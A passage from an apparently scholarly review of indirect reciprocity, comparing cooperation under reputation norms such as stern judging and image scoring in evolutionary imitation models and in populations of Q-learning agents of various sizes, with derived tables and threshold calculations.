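| Stern judging | 90% | 82% |
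| Simple standing | 91% | 83% |
| Image scoring | 16% | 16% |
| Shunning | 9% | 9% |

Population size affects cooperation by changing how long discriminators persist. Santos and colleagues found the most cooperation under stern judging at every size they studied. Simple standing did worse in small populations but matched stern judging in large ones. Shunning did poorly, and image scoring was generally the worst of the four norms, except in very small populations.

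The study plots these results as curves. Solving its equations for stern judging gives the following values:

| Population size (N) | Cooperation rate | Time in universal defection | Discriminators needed to out-earn defectors | Newcomers before the population leaves defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 16% | 3 | about 13 |
| 10 | 81% | 2% | 4 | about 25 |
| 50 | 82% | under 0.1% | 14 | about 540 |

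Cooperation is already close to its maximum with ten agents. The population spends nearly half its time with discriminators and nearly half with paradoxical discriminators, who cooperate just as much under this norm. With five agents, chance more often returns the population to defection.

The last two columns show a disadvantage of large populations that the cooperation rate does not show. The first few discriminators in a defecting population earn less than the defectors, so they can spread only by luck until there are enough of them to benefit from one another. As N grows from 5 to 50, the share of discriminators needed falls from 60% of the population to 28%, but the number needed rises from 3 to 14. A large population therefore takes much longer to escape defection. The long-run average cooperation rate stays high because it is even rarer for a large population to change from discriminators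 to defectors.

Simple standing needs a larger population because it protects discriminators poorly against unconditional helpers. Both usually have good reputations, and discriminators gain an advantage only by refusing to help the roughly 8% of partners in bad standing. With ten agents, a single unconditional helper takes over a population of discriminators 5.8% of the time, not far below the 10% expected from chance alone, compared with 0.4% under stern judging. Once everyone helps unconditionally, defectors easily take over. By the same equations, in a population of ten under simple standing, everyone defects about 44% of the time, and the overall cooperation rate is only about 45%.

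In a population of 100, a small but steady payoff advantage affects the outcome more than luck does. A helper replaces the discriminators less than 0.01% of the time, compared with 1% for a newcomer with no payoff advantage or disadvantage.

Some errors help simple standing. If nobody made mistakes, everyone in a population of discriminators and helpers would be in good standing, and the two strategies would behave identically. Failed donations give some players bad reputations, and discriminators can save resources by not donating to them. When such failures are rare, simple standing loses this benefit, and in large populations stern judging becomes the only norm that supports cooperation.

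*Indirect reciprocity in finite populations of explorative agents* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos) reports that high exploration rates, meaning frequent random changes of strategy, also increase cooperation under simple standing and image scoring, although stern judging still does best.

### Checking the 70% benchmark

Anastassacos and colleagues compare cooperation among their Q-learners with the level that imitation models predict for about ten agents under stern judging at b/c = 5. They give the predicted level as "as much as 75%" in one place, citing Santos and colleagues, and as "as much as 70%" in another, without giving the settings behind the second figure.

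Neither number appears in Santos and colleagues' text. For ten agents, their equations give 81% at the published error rates, so both figures are probably too low. The lower figure is close to the result for five agents. The discrepancy does not change the comparison much, because the Q-learners fell far short of all three values.

The error rates matter more. Under stern judging, cooperation reaches at most 82%, mostly because 8% of intended help never arrives and bad reputations follow. Without these failures, but with the other errors unchanged, discriminators would cooperate 96% of the time. No single percentage can therefore serve as a benchmark for every population of ten agents, and a careful comparison of imitators and Q-learners would give both the same error rates.

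### What infinite-population analysis leaves out

Glynatsi and colleagues ask whether a rare alternative action rule would earn less than the majority's rule in an infinitely large population, where the rare rule can never spread by luck. This is a narrower question than the one Santos and colleagues ask.

With b = 5, c = 1 and only the 1% assignment error, discriminators pass this test under stern judging, simple standing and shunning, but fail it under image scoring because helping a bad partner also benefits the helper.

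Santos and colleagues find the same division in small populations, so the infinite-population analysis is a good guide on this question even for very small groups. Under the three norms that pass the infinite-population test, no alternative strategy has a selective advantage over discriminators in populations of 5 to 130 agents.

The infinite-population analysis is a poor predictor of how much agents cooperate. Stern judging and simple standing both pass its test, yet with ten agents stern judging produces 81% cooperation and simple standing about 45%. Shunning also passes, although its discriminators help only 9% of the time. The analysis also treats universal defection as permanent, because a rare discriminator in an infinite population never meets another one. In a population of ten, four discriminators are enough to earn more than the defectors.

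### When more than two agents play each game

Population size is the number of agents who can meet, which differs from the number who play in one game. Suzuki and Akiyama examined the number of players per game in *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring*, and their *Evolutionary phenomena of indirect reciprocity in n-person games* extends the analysis to games with as many as 50 players. The population is infinite and forms new random groups of n in every round. A cooperator gives up c, and the other n − 1 members of the group share the benefit b equally.

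The main strategy is the strict discriminator, which cooperates only if everyone else in its group has a good reputation. It can be stable under image scoring in games with three or more players, although discriminators are not stable under this norm in two-player games.

The difference comes from how accidental defections spread. In a two-player game, an accidental defection sets off a chain of refusals among discriminators, but an unconditional helper avoids it because its reputation is always good. The helper therefore earns more than the discriminators and can replace them. In a three-player game, a helper may share a group with an agent that has a bad reputation. The third player then refuses to contribute, and the helper also loses its share of the benefit.

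For large n, strict discriminators are stable if

$$\frac{c}{b} < \frac{wq}{1+wq}, \qquad q=(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$$

where w is the probability of another round and ε is the chance that an intended cooperative act fails. With w = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit on c/b is 0.43 for 20 players and 0.35 for 50.

Larger games make strict discriminators more stable against unconditional helpers but also make their cooperation more fragile. Everyone starts with a good reputation, so 99% of strict discriminators cooperate in the first round. In groups of 50, only about 60% cooperate in the second round, because many groups now contain at least one member with a bad reputation, and almost nobody cooperates in the third. Averaged over all rounds, the cooperation rate is about 15%, compared with 42% in groups of three.

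Cooperation can also rise and fall repeatedly. With four players, c/b = 1/12 and the same w and ε, Suzuki and Akiyama found that no single strategy was stable. At some mutation rates, the population cycled from defectors to strict discriminators, then to more lenient strategies, and back to defectors.

### Tit-for-tat and reputation in small groups

Agents in small groups can also use direct reciprocity. The standard strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a new partner and then repeats what that partner did in their last encounter. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, let tit-for-tat compete with image-scoring discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors in groups of 3, 6 and 10.

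Phelps estimated the payoffs for every possible mix of strategies from 100,000 simulations each. The groups came from a larger population in which more successful strategies became more common, and Phelps followed this process from 1,000 random starting mixes. Helping cost 0.1 and gave the recipient 1. Average payoffs in groups of three, after 100 interactions, included these:

| Group | Tit-for-tat | Discriminator | Defector |
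|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Two tit-for-tat, one defector | 0.45 | – | 0.06 |
| Two discriminators, one defector | – | 0.15 | 0.03 |

In the mixed group, the discriminator does slightly better than tit-for-tat because it can learn from how the defector treats another agent, whereas tit-for-tat has to be exploited once before it stops cooperating. But two discriminators do badly together, because image scoring lowers their reputations whenever they refuse the defector, and they then refuse each other. Two tit-for-tat agents keep cooperating because they ignore how their partner treats the defector.

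Neither tit-for-tat nor the discriminator strategy drove out the other. Phelps varied the number of interactions in groups of six from 5 to 50 and found that tit-for-tat was on average less common than discriminators but more common than unconditional helpers. When repeat meetings were rare, tit-for-tat behaved almost exactly like unconditional help because it nearly always faced new partners. Its frequency approached that of discriminators as repeat meetings increased. Both strategies also survived in groups of ten when Phelps cut the benefit of help from 10 times its cost to 3.5 times.

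Far fewer starting mixes also led to universal defection when groups of ten had 100 interactions instead of 13. Each pair met 2.2 times on average instead of 0.3, and each agent's reputation also reflected more of its behaviour, so agents had better information for both kinds of reciprocity.

Direct and indirect reciprocity are hard to separate because a partner's reputation can reflect how the partner treated the observer. With two agents, an image score based on the last action records what the partner last did to the observer, so discriminating and tit-for-tat are the same strategy. With N agents meeting at random, the chance that a partner's last rated action was toward the observer is 1/(N − 1), so the overlap shrinks as the group grows.

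A fall in cooperation from N = 10 to N = 50 might reflect the loss of direct retaliation as well as a weakness in the reputation system. Evolutionary models can limit direct retaliation by design. In Santos and colleagues' model, agents see only reputations and cannot recognise individual partners, while in Pacheco and colleagues' model, each pair plays only once per generation.

Large populations do not always favour reputation. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated agents on simple networks and found that direct reciprocity with unlimited memory dominated in larger populations too. Agents who keep meeting the same few neighbours can still rely on personal experience, however large the population is.

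### Imitation as a guide to reward-driven learning

The imitation models are most useful for comparing norms. They show how much cooperation discriminators can achieve at given error rates, and which strategies could displace them. A Q-learner faces the same payoffs, so a norm that leaves 91% of discriminators in bad standing is unlikely to work for it either.

We can infer much less from imitation models about whether learners will reach cooperation. In an imitation model, a newcomer keeps its whole strategy for a while, so several discriminators can accumulate and start helping one another. A Q-learner usually explores one action at a time, so discriminators are much less likely to accumulate.

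Long-run averages also don't reflect the length of an experiment. A population of 50 imitators spends almost all its time cooperating, but if it starts from universal defection, about 540 new strategies have to appear before it leaves that state. A shorter run could easily end with no cooperation, even though the long-run prediction is 82% cooperation.

Population size affects imitators and Q-learners differently. Imitators compare their payoffs with those of others, so helping a rival counts against them. Their effective cost of unconditional help is c + b/(N − 1), which is 2.25 with five agents, 1.56 with ten and 1.10 with fifty. A Q-learner considers only its own reward, so its immediate cost is 1 at every population size. Imitators in very small populations therefore face a disadvantage that Q-learners do not, and an increase in cooperation with N among imitators is weak evidence that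 Q-learners will follow the same trend.

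## Ten Q-learners under a fixed norm and under norms of their own

Anastassacos and colleagues cite predictions of up to 70% or 75% cooperation for about ten imitators under stern judging at b/c = 5. When they gave ten Q-learners the same norm and payoffs, nearly all learned to defect. Chiva Gil (2026) revised this pessimistic result in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reporting cooperation among 500 Q-learners under stern judging and finding that the outcome depends heavily on the learning algorithm and on what the agents observe. The earlier experiment is still useful because it shows where individual learners get stuck and how much help they need to get out.

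### Defection despite a good norm

In each episode, 200 randomly drawn pairs played the two-sided game, so each of the ten agents played about 40 times. A central party rated both players after every encounter using the stern judging norm, and got one rating in a thousand wrong. The agents had a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, and they explored 10% of the time throughout. Each agent learned from a memory of its recent encounters, which it refreshed every episode so that it would not learn from behaviour its partners had since dropped.

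Anastassacos and colleagues ran this 20 times, for 10,000 episodes each, and measured the average payoff over the second half of the episodes as a share of the maximum cooperative payoff. In the two-sided game, every cooperative act adds b − c to the group's total, so this share equals the cooperation rate.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2 or 5, the agents hardly cooperated. At a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5, stern judging produced almost the same results as a control norm that labels everybody bad. At b/c = 10, cooperation reached about 40%.

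Exploration keeps these cooperation rates above 0% and below 100%. An agent that has settled on defection still cooperates 5% of the time by accident. Discriminators sometimes refuse a good partner by accident and lose their good reputation, so a population of them would cooperate about 90% of the time. If every run at b/c = 10 ended near one of these two limits, an average of 40% would mean that about eight runs in 20 learned to cooperate. The published figure is an average, so the runs could also all have ended somewhere in between.

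Cooperation was an equilibrium at all three benefits, since the experiment easily met Geng and colleagues' stability condition for the leading eight. Exploration would have made little difference. Among discriminators who explored 10% of the time, an agent that gained 1 by defecting would still have lost about 4.5 in its next encounter at b/c = 5, and about 1.8 at b/c = 2. Cooperation therefore failed at b/c = 5 because the agents did not learn the equilibrium.

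### What a good label is worth

Anastassacos and colleagues trace the failure to two coordination problems. Agents must agree on how to assign labels and on how to act on them. Imposing stern judging solves the first problem, but agents must still work out whether "good" means "help this agent" or "refuse this agent".

The paper numbers the 16 action rules by writing an agent's four decisions as a binary number, with 1 for cooperation. Four of these rules ignore the agent's own reputation:

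| Action rule | Bits | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 0 | 0000 | Always defects |
| Rule 5 | 0101 | Helps partners labelled good (the discriminator) |
| Rule 10 | 1010 | Helps partners labelled bad (the paradoxical discriminator) |
| Rule 15 | 1111 | Always cooperates |

Rules 5 and 10 are mirror images, and either works if everybody shares it. A short calculation shows what happens in a mixed population. Let d be the share of an agent's partners who play rule 5, and p the share who play rule 10. With a good label instead of a bad one, the agent gains b from every partner of the first kind and loses b from every partner of the second. To keep a good label when it meets a good partner, it has to pay c. Leaving out discounting, helping good partners is worthwhile only if

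$$b\,(d-p) > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d-p > \frac{c}{b}$$

At b/c = 5, discriminators must therefore lead paradoxical discriminators by more than 20 percentage points for helping good partners to be worthwhile. If paradoxical discriminators lead by that much, it is worthwhile to help bad partners instead. When neither group has such a lead, neither label is worth the help needed to earn it, and the best reply is to defect against everyone.

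This explains why cooperation tends to collapse among learners that start without a convention. Early in a run, an agent's partners are about as likely to favour one reading of the label as the other, so d − p is close to zero and reputation has almost no value. Agents learn to defect, which lowers both d and p and makes the label even less useful.

One reading can occasionally gain a large enough lead by chance. An agent in a group of ten has nine partners, so it needs a surplus of two discriminators among them at b/c = 5 but only one at b/c = 10. A surplus of one is more likely to occur by chance, which fits the partial success at b/c = 10.

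Anastassacos and colleagues give two reasons of their own, which are compatible with this. First, a Q-learner evaluates its actions as if the other agents will not change, and defection is better against a fixed set of partners who ignore reputation. Second, behaviour is so volatile at first that an agent's early observations are poor predictors of the strategies its partners will eventually adopt.

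Once all the learners defect, only noise can move them out of defection. Geng and colleagues' formula for the two-player stag hunt implies that a lower learning rate makes this escape rarer. Their simulations used ten times the learning rate used here and much more exploration at the start, and Q-learners that initially favoured defection could reach each of the leading eight strategies. The formula doesn't give an escape rate for ten separate learners, but the low learning rate is one plausible reason why these ten never left defection at b/c = 5.

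### Two fixed agents among ten

One remedy is to seed the population with agents that don't learn. Anastassacos and colleagues made some of the ten agents fixed discriminators, let the rest learn for 50,000 episodes, and kept b/c at 5. Under stern judging, a discriminator always has a good label apart from rare rating errors, so learners always gain by cooperating with it if the payoff is large enough.

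With one seed, the average payoff started at about 2.5 and quickly fell to nearly zero, just as it did without seeds. With two seeds, it stayed near zero for about 400 episodes, then climbed to roughly 3.75 out of a possible 4 by about episode 550 and stayed there. Anastassacos and colleagues report that without seeds, every agent learned to defect unconditionally, and with two seeds, every learner became a discriminator. No paradoxical discriminators remained, so the seeds had determined what the label meant.

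The same calculation predicts that one seed should fail and two succeed. While all the learners defect, p is zero and d is the share of seeds among a learner's partners. One seed among nine partners is 11%, below the 20% threshold, and two seeds are 22%, just above it. With two seeds, a learner does better by discriminating even if every other learner defects, so universal defection among the learners is no longer an equilibrium. After one learner switches, the others face three discriminators among their nine partners, and the incentive to switch grows by half. This would produce a long flat stretch followed by a fairly quick rise, as in the experiment.

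Seeds thus do more than point learners towards one of several equilibria. If there are enough of them, they remove the bad one.

The seeds' behaviour also depends on the norm. The control norm labels everybody bad, so the seeds cooperate with nobody. As Anastassacos and colleagues added more seeds, cooperation fell from about 10% towards zero.

The seeding result suggests that the learners in this test probably saw both their own reputation and their partner's. The description of the design is ambiguous on this point. The 16 action rules require both reputations, but Anastassacos and colleagues write of the Q-tables that "states correspond to opponents' reputations". An agent that saw only its partner's reputation could not connect a defection with the loss of its own standing. As long as its behaviour stayed the same, defection would on average look better by exactly c, however many seeds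 there were, so two seeds could hardly have drawn the whole group out of defection. The distinction matters because Chiva Gil identifies the observed state as one of the choices that decide whether learners cooperate.

### Whether 20% is enough in a larger group

Anastassacos and colleagues write that the need for seeds to make up 20% of the population "holds for different population sizes". They do not name the other sizes or show any data for them, and the seeding experiment they describe used ten agents. They argue that a learner must meet reciprocating partners with a certain probability, which stays constant if the number of seeds grows in proportion to the population.

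We can check this reasoning with the threshold above. The table shows what a good label is worth to a learner when all the other learners defect. This value has to exceed the cost of 1. The table uses b/c = 5 and applies the discount factor of 0.99 once per encounter. The last column assumes that an episode still has 200 encounters.

| Population size (N) | Seeds at 20% | Chance that a partner is a seed | Worth of a good label | Meetings with seeds per learner per episode |
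|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 22.2% | 1.10 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 20.4% | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 100 | 20.0% | 0.99 | 0.2 |

The argument is broadly right. The share of partners who respond to reputation is what matters, so the number of seeds has to grow roughly in proportion to N. But even if seeds remain a fixed share of the population, a learner's chance of meeting one changes slightly with N, because a learner cannot meet itself. With two seeds among ten agents, two of a learner's nine possible partners are seeds (22%). With ten among fifty, ten of 49 are (20%).

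Such a small difference matters here because at b/c = 5 the threshold lies almost exactly at 20%. The first learner to switch from defection to discrimination gains about 0.10 per encounter in a group of ten, less than 0.01 in a group of fifty, and nothing in groups of more than about 80. In these larger groups, learners might still switch by luck, but they have almost none of the incentive that made two seeds sufficient among ten agents.

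One more seed would restore it, because with eleven seeds among fifty agents, a good label is worth 1.11, slightly more than in the original experiment. Making somewhat more than 20% of the agents seeds would therefore work at every population size.

The 20% also depends on the payoffs, since the threshold is c/b. By the same calculation, ten agents would need five seeds at b/c = 2 and one at b/c = 10, while fifty agents would need 25 seeds at b/c = 2 and five at b/c = 10. Anastassacos and colleagues tested seeding only at b/c = 5, so their experiment cannot show whether the required share changes this way.

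If learners also discount the steps at which they do not play, the proportion of seeds needed rises with population size. With the effective discount for random pairing, two seeds are still enough for ten agents, but fifty agents need 13 seeds instead of ten. This extra discounting probably does not apply here, because each agent learns from a sequence of its own encounters.

Time is less of an obstacle. A learner in a group of fifty plays a fifth as often per episode as one in a group of ten, so a change that took about 550 episodes among ten agents would take about 2,750 among fifty if the incentive were equally strong. That is well within the 50,000 episodes of the seeding experiment. A weaker incentive would slow the learners further, and a test with ten and then eleven seeds among fifty agents would show by how much.

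### Introspective rewards

Seeds require control over part of the population. The other remedy changes what every agent is rewarded for. Anastassacos and colleagues add an "introspective" reward, which is the payoff an agent would get if it met a copy of itself. They give the combined reward as

$$R_i = \alpha U_i + (1-\alpha) S_i$$

where Uᵢ is the agent's payoff from the actual encounter and Sᵢ is its payoff against its copy. The simulated encounter uses the agent's current reputation but does not change it.

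By this formula, α = 0 means full introspection and α = 1 means none. In the text, however, α = 1 means full introspection, and the results fit only that reading, because at α = 0 every agent learned to defect, as it did without introspective rewards. The two weights in the formula are probably swapped. Below, α is the weight on introspection.

Anastassacos and colleagues also interpret α as acting like the probability of meeting an agent of one's own type. Under this interpretation, a helper surrounded by defectors always loses c and gains b with probability α, so helping is worthwhile once α exceeds c/b, or 0.2 at these payoffs. This threshold does not depend on population size because an agent's copy is always available, so the incentive to cooperate should be as strong in a group of 500 as in a group of ten.

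Introspective rewards alone raised cooperation to at most 75%. Too much introspection reduced cooperation, which fell to about 50% at α = 1, where an agent's reward no longer depends on its real partners. The paper gives the best α as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another.

At α = 0.6, agents still did not settle on one reading of the label. According to Anastassacos and colleagues, 45% became discriminators, 37.5% became paradoxical discriminators and 12.5% always defected. Introspection gave most agents a reason to cooperate conditionally, but no reason to prefer one reading over the other. A discriminator in good standing helps a copy of itself that is also good and earns 4, and a paradoxical discriminator in bad standing helps a copy that is also bad and earns the same. Stern judging then keeps each of them in the standing that suits its rule.

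When both kinds occur in one population, they form two camps. Discriminators stay good and paradoxical discriminators stay bad, and each camp helps its own members and refuses the rest. If every run had contained the mixture above, the agents would have cooperated in only about 44% of encounters. Reported cooperation was much higher, so in most runs the agents probably agreed on one reading, "good" in some runs and "bad" in others. The runs that stayed divided lowered the average. In a divided population, neither camp has a lead of 20 points, so the ordinary payoffs again favour defection. This agrees with the paper's observation that divided populations sometimes allowed unconditional defectors to emerge.

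With α = 0.6, Anastassacos and colleagues found that seeding 5% of the population was enough for at least 90% cooperation, which is about as much as agents can reach while they explore 10% of the time. These seeds are far too few to make a good reputation profitable by themselves, but they only have to break the tie between two readings that introspection leaves equally attractive.

However, 5% of ten agents is half an agent, so the result must come from a larger population, such as 20 agents with one seed, or from an average over runs with and without a seed. The paper describes neither, so the result is uncertain evidence of how many seeds a group of a given size needs.

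This combination may work better in larger groups, where chance imbalances are relatively small. If N agents each pick a reading at random, the larger camp typically leads by about √N agents, which is about 3 in a group of 10, 7 in a group of 50 and 22 in a group of 500. Seeding 5% of these groups adds an average of 0.5, 2.5 and 25 agents to one side, respectively, so the same percentage of seeds would have more influence over which reading prevails in a larger group. The paper reports no test of this prediction.

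### Learning how to rate as well as how to act

In their hardest test, Anastassacos and colleagues removed the central party and had a randomly chosen agent rate both players after each encounter. This agent saw each player's action and the reputation of that player's partner, and learned whether to answer "good" or "bad" for each of the four possible combinations. Agents still received rewards only for playing, so they now faced both coordination problems at once.

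Without help, the agents again quickly learned to defect unconditionally. This removed any chance of learning a useful norm, because ratings have no consequences when nobody acts on them. Agents need informative ratings to learn to respond to them, but they can learn to give such ratings only if their partners already respond.

Seeding was much less effective than under a fixed norm. Even when half the population consisted of fixed discriminators, the learners cooperated with one another only 30% of the time. Five of a learner's nine potential partners then responded to reputation, which is above the earlier threshold of 20%. But that threshold assumes that helping a good partner reliably earns a good label. If raters assign labels at random, a learner gains nothing by helping, however many discriminators it meets.

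More generally, if helping a good partner raises the chance of a good label by r, the condition becomes r·b·(d − p) > c. Stern judging with rare errors keeps r close to 1. With five seeds among nine partners and b/c = 5, r has to be above 0.36, so quite unreliable ratings would be enough, but r is below 0.36 when raters have not yet learned a norm.

Introspective rewards alone worked better than seeds alone, though they left the agents' strategies uncoordinated. Combining the two worked best, and cooperation peaked at 80% with half the population seeded and α = 0.6. Anastassacos and colleagues report that 80% of the agents learned to discriminate and 12.5% always defected. As raters, 75% adopted image scoring and 20% adopted the norm that labels everybody bad.

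Image scoring is easier to learn than stern judging, although its poor record in the evolutionary models makes it a surprising choice. A rater using stern judging must consider the partner's label as well as the player's action, and labels are unreliable early in learning. Image scoring uses only the action, so its ratings can become informative before the other ratings are reliable.

Anastassacos and colleagues describe image scoring with discriminators as a stable equilibrium. This is doubtful in general, because under this norm learners that are free to choose have a reason to help bad partners too. Seeds cannot switch to helping bad partners, so half the population keeps discriminating even if another strategy would earn a higher reward.

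Errors also reduce cooperation under image scoring. A discriminator takes on its partner's label, because it becomes good by helping a good partner and bad by refusing a bad one. If exploration leads agents to act or rate wrongly with equal probability in both directions, labels drift until half of them are good, and discriminators then cooperate in only half of their encounters. This happens at any positive error rate, but takes longer when errors are rare.

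The reported 80% is well above that, possibly because of how the seeds rated others, which the paper does not specify. If the seeds rated by stern judging while the learners used image scoring, the seeds would keep correcting wrong labels. With half the ratings from each group and 10% exploration among the learners, cooperation would be about 89% if every learner also discriminated. The seeds may therefore have supplied part of the norm as well as half of the behaviour, so it is hard to say how much of the 80% the learners achieved by themselves.

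The results for learned norms also don't show what would happen in a larger group. Even if the proportion of seeds stayed at one half, agents would have less to gain by rating well and less experience to learn from. A careful rating can benefit the rater directly if the rater is the next to play with the agent it rated, but this happens less often as the group grows. Each agent also rates fewer encounters per episode, about 20 of the 200 in the smaller group and about four in the larger one.

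## Q-learners in populations of up to 500

The 500 Q-learners that Chiva Gil simulated under stern judging learned to cooperate, unlike the ten Q-learners. The description of this experiment mentions no seeded agents or additional rewards, so the difference must come from the learners, the payoffs or the population size.

### Five norms and 500 learners

At each time step, agents pair up at random and play the two-sided game. Each agent sees its own reputation and its partner's, and a central party then rates both players by a fixed norm. Chiva Gil plots the cooperation rate over 800 episodes for five norms. Under stern judging and simple standing, the agents became discriminators and cooperated. Under image scoring, shunning and a control norm that labels everybody bad, they fell into mutual defection.

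This is good evidence that reputation sustained the cooperation. In a population of 500, an agent meets any particular partner about once in 499 encounters, so direct retaliation can hardly matter. The cooperation also can't have come only from optimistic starting estimates, because it would then have appeared under the control norm too.

The three-page paper does not report the learning rate, discount factor, episode length or b/c ratio behind its learning curves, and it shows curves for only one population size. If all 500 agents play at every step, which is the natural reading, no agent has to wait for an encounter, and this removes one disadvantage of large populations.

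The calculation used for the ten learners, extended to other norms, explains most of the differences. Write L for the lead of discriminators over paradoxical discriminators among an agent's partners (d − p earlier), so that a good label is worth bL. An agent's gain from each of the two things a discriminator does is as follows:

| Norm | Gain from helping a good partner | Gain from refusing a bad partner |
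|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bL − c | bL + c |
| Simple standing | bL − c | c |
| Shunning | bL − c | c |
| Image scoring | bL − c | c − bL |
| Everybody bad | −c | c |

Under image scoring, the two gains cannot both be positive. Learners that find it worthwhile to help good partners therefore start to help everyone, L falls, and a good label loses its value.

Shunning gives agents the same incentives as simple standing, but it leaves so few partners in good standing that agents get few chances to learn that helping such partners increases their own reward.

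### Why agents need to see their own reputation

Chiva Gil identifies the learning algorithm and the observed state as the two design choices that determine whether learners cooperate. The state matters because the one-step update can credit a good reputation to the action that earned it only if the next observed state includes the agent's own reputation.

Geng and colleagues give formulas for the long-run values that an agent learns among discriminators when it sees both reputations. With b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.99 and reputations that are always visible, the values for a good partner are these:

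| Own reputation | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 396.05 |
| Bad | 395 | 391.05 |

Defecting earns 1 more immediately but moves the agent to the lower row, which reduces its discounted future reward by 4.95. Cooperation is therefore better by 3.95 in both rows.

If the agent sees only its partner's reputation, the two rows merge into one. The agent usually cooperates but explores 10% of the time, so its reputation is good in 95% of encounters. Among discriminators who are always in good standing, it earns 3.75 on average when it cooperates and 4.75 when it defects. The next situation looks the same to it either way, so defection appears better by exactly 1, whatever the discount factor. The agent therefore drifts towards defection even though everyone around it is cooperating. This happens at any population size because the information it lacks is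 its own reputation.

This alone would explain the failure of the ten learners if they saw only the partner's reputation, as the text of Anastassacos and colleagues says. But their action rules use both reputations, and the rise in cooperation to about 40% at b/c = 10 is hard to reconcile with defection having an advantage of c at every benefit. Chiva Gil reports results only for agents that see both reputations, so the paper does not show how much cooperation would fall if agents saw only their partner's.

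### Four versions of Q-learning

Chiva Gil also compared four learning algorithms under stern judging, at b/c ratios from 2 to 8. The paper names them without defining them, but the names are fairly clear:

| Algorithm | How it probably updates the table |
|---|---|
| Online Q | After every encounter, using the best next action |
| Online SARSA | After every encounter, using the next action the agent actually takes |
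| Average batch Q | Once per entry after a batch of encounters, using their average |
| Sequential batch Q | After a batch of encounters, going through them one at a time |

Chiva Gil reports the cooperation rates only as curves, and concludes that two features help learners reach cooperation: randomness in the updates, and an effective learning rate that depends on how often the agent visits each entry, as in sequential batch Q. The paper calls updates with this kind of learning rate "frequency-adjusted", but elsewhere the term usually describes the opposite, a correction that gives rarely tried actions larger steps so that all estimates change at the same average speed.

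How often an agent tries each action can matter. Suppose an agent values defection at 5 and cooperation at 4 because its partners have been cooperating. The partners then all switch to defection, so its reward falls to 0 for defecting and −1 for cooperating. For simplicity, the agent ignores future rewards and has a learning rate of 0.1. In its next 20 encounters, it defects 19 times and cooperates once, by exploration.

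With average batch Q, each estimate moves a tenth of the way to its new value. The estimate for defection falls to 4.5 and the one for cooperation to 3.5, so the agent keeps defecting. With sequential batch Q, the estimate for defection moves 19 times and falls to about 0.7, while the estimate for cooperation moves once and falls to 3.5, so the agent now prefers to cooperate.

That preference rests on an outdated estimate, and in a game without reputations it would lead only to a cycle. Under stern judging, however, agents who go back to helping good partners also regain good labels. If many do so at about the same time, L may rise above c/b, making cooperation worthwhile even under an up-to-date estimate. This is a plausible explanation for Chiva Gil's finding, though the paper does not test it.

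The evidence on how randomness in learning affects cooperation comes mostly from pairs of learners. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each could see both players' moves from the previous round. Random fluctuations in learning made them more cooperative, as did a high discount factor, little exploration and a small learning rate.

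This could carry over to 500 agents because noise can change how often agents discriminate on average. Independent fluctuations largely cancel out in a large population, but only around that average. If noisy estimates lead each agent to discriminate 30% of the time instead of 10%, about 150 of the 500 agents will be discriminating at any moment instead of 50, even if their fluctuations are independent.

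The algorithm may not explain why the ten-agent experiment failed. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners stored each episode's encounters and then applied the ordinary one-step update to them, which seems closer to sequential than to average batch Q. Their learning rate of 0.01 or their starting estimates could be responsible instead. Chiva Gil does not report rerunning that experiment with a different algorithm.

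### The tipping point

In Chiva Gil's successful runs, discriminators and defectors competed at first. Once enough agents discriminated, the whole population quickly moved to cooperation. This fits the threshold L = c/b. Above that threshold, agents gain by helping good partners, and each new discriminator makes a good label more valuable for everyone else.

Stern judging needed fewer discriminators than simple standing to reach this point. The threshold for helping good partners is the same under both norms, so the difference probably comes from how agents learn to treat bad ones. At b/c = 5 and L = 0.3, an agent gains 2.5 by refusing a bad partner under stern judging, but only 1 under simple standing. Because a smaller gain is harder to learn, more agents may continue to help everybody under simple standing, and these agents add nothing to L.

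The starting mix of strategies also matters in a population of imitators. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) simulated 100 agents who copied successful strategies while a separate learning agent chose the norm. They tested the trained norm-setter from every possible starting mix of discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors, with b/c = 10. It could bring about cooperation from more of these mixes when it saw more encounters before each choice, but populations made up mainly of unconditional helpers and defectors still tended towards universal defection. Pires and colleagues leave the effect of population size to future work.

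### How population size acts on a tipping point

A simple illustration shows what population size can do. Suppose that a population reaches cooperation if at least 40% of its agents start as discriminators, and defection otherwise. By the calculation above, 40% would be the threshold at b/c = 2.5 if nobody were a paradoxical discriminator. Each agent independently starts as a discriminator with a certain probability. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that the population starts at or above the threshold:

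| Probability that an agent starts as a discriminator | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 12% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.4 | 66% | 62% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 83% | 94% | over 99.99% |

With a probability of 0.2, five agents reach the threshold by luck about a quarter of the time, and fifty almost never do. With a probability of 0.5, fifty agents reach it more reliably than five. A larger population makes the more likely outcome more certain, whether that outcome is good or bad, so the same increase in N can help one learning algorithm and harm another.

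These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the experiments. Real learners are not independent, because they influence one another from the first encounter. Later fluctuations can also carry a population across the threshold in either direction, more easily when the population is small.

Even so, the illustration suggests that luck did not produce cooperation among the 500 learners. If agents start with random tables, about half ignore the labels, and the rest are equally likely to respond to them in either way. One reading of the labels then typically leads by about √(N/2) agents, which is 22% of a population of 10, 10% of a population of 50 and 3% of a population of 500. Even at b/c = 8, the highest ratio Chiva Gil tested, the lead has to exceed 12.5%, which would often happen by chance at the start with 10 agents but almost never with 500.

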